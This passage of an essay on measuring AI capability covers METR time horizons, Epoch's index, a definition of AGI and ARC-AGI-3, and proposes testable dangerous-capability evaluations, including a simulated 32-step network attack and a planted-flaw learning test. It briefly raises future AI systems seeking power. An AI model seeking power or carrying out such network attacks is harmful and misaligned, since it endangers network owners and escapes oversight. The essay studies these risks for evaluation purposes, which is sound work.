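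The time horizon also supports forecasts that could turn out to be wrong. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, if it was 16 hours in March 2026, it should reach 128 hours, or just over three working weeks, in March 2027. However, METR said in May that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so it would need longer tasks to check this forecast. Its results also depend on statistical choices, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

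Epoch's index is less affected by tests that become too easy, because it combines many tests, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning. A single total can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. In Lee's separate scores, Astra has a record 170 for mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 for software engineering. Someone worried about hacking would probably care more about the software engineering scores.

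*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory. These areas are based on a theory of human mental abilities that Chollet also discusses. GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old models, scored 27% and 57%.

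On-the-spot reasoning, the area closest to what ARC tests, accounts for only a tenth of the total score. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% overall and still be severely limited by this deficit. The separate scores are more useful than the total. A model that can't retain new memories would have difficulty running a long secret campaign, but it could still help someone with an attack that takes an afternoon.

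All these measures describe skill or learning, not harm, and the best one to use depends on the claim. METR's measure suits a claim that AI systems will soon carry out month-long projects alone, while ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to a claim that they will cope with obstacles they have never seen.

### Testing specific capabilities instead

A risk argument can be sound without one overall measure of intelligence, as long as it names specific capabilities that someone can test. Climate researchers assess harm in much the same way. They can measure sea level, heat and crop yields separately, so they don't need a single unit of "climate danger".

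For example, someone might claim that by the end of 2027, a model anyone can download will complete AISI's simulated 32-step network attack in at least half of its attempts, even when defenders respond. This claim can be tested because it has a deadline and a clear measure of success, and it could easily be false. Estimating harm would still require knowing how many real networks are as weak as the simulated one, which security researchers can also investigate.

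This reply has limits. Testers may leave out the capability that turns out to matter. A system's failure on a test is less informative than its success, because a better harness might have changed the result, as it did for Astra. A claim that future systems will seek power also needs evidence about their goals, which neither ARC nor a test of hacking skill provides.

Learning efficiency could be one of the capabilities to test. In his 2019 paper, Chollet suggested taking an AI trained on one game, such as Dota 2, and testing it on related games that its developers had never seen, such as League of Legends. Its score would depend on how much experience it needed to reach a fixed level of skill, adjusted for how different the new games were. This measure is closer to his formula than the share of puzzles solved is.

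Researchers could apply the same design to a dangerous skill. They might invent a programming language, plant security flaws in programs written in it, and count how many worked examples each of 20 models needs before it can find eight out of ten flaws. They could then check whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict those counts better than Epoch's index. If the ARC scores predict better, a high score would be a useful warning that a model could pick up dangerous skills after its release. If Epoch's index predicts the counts just as well, ARC would add little to a safety assessment. The researchers would have to keep the language secret and invent a new one for each round, because a developer could otherwise train its models on the language in advance.
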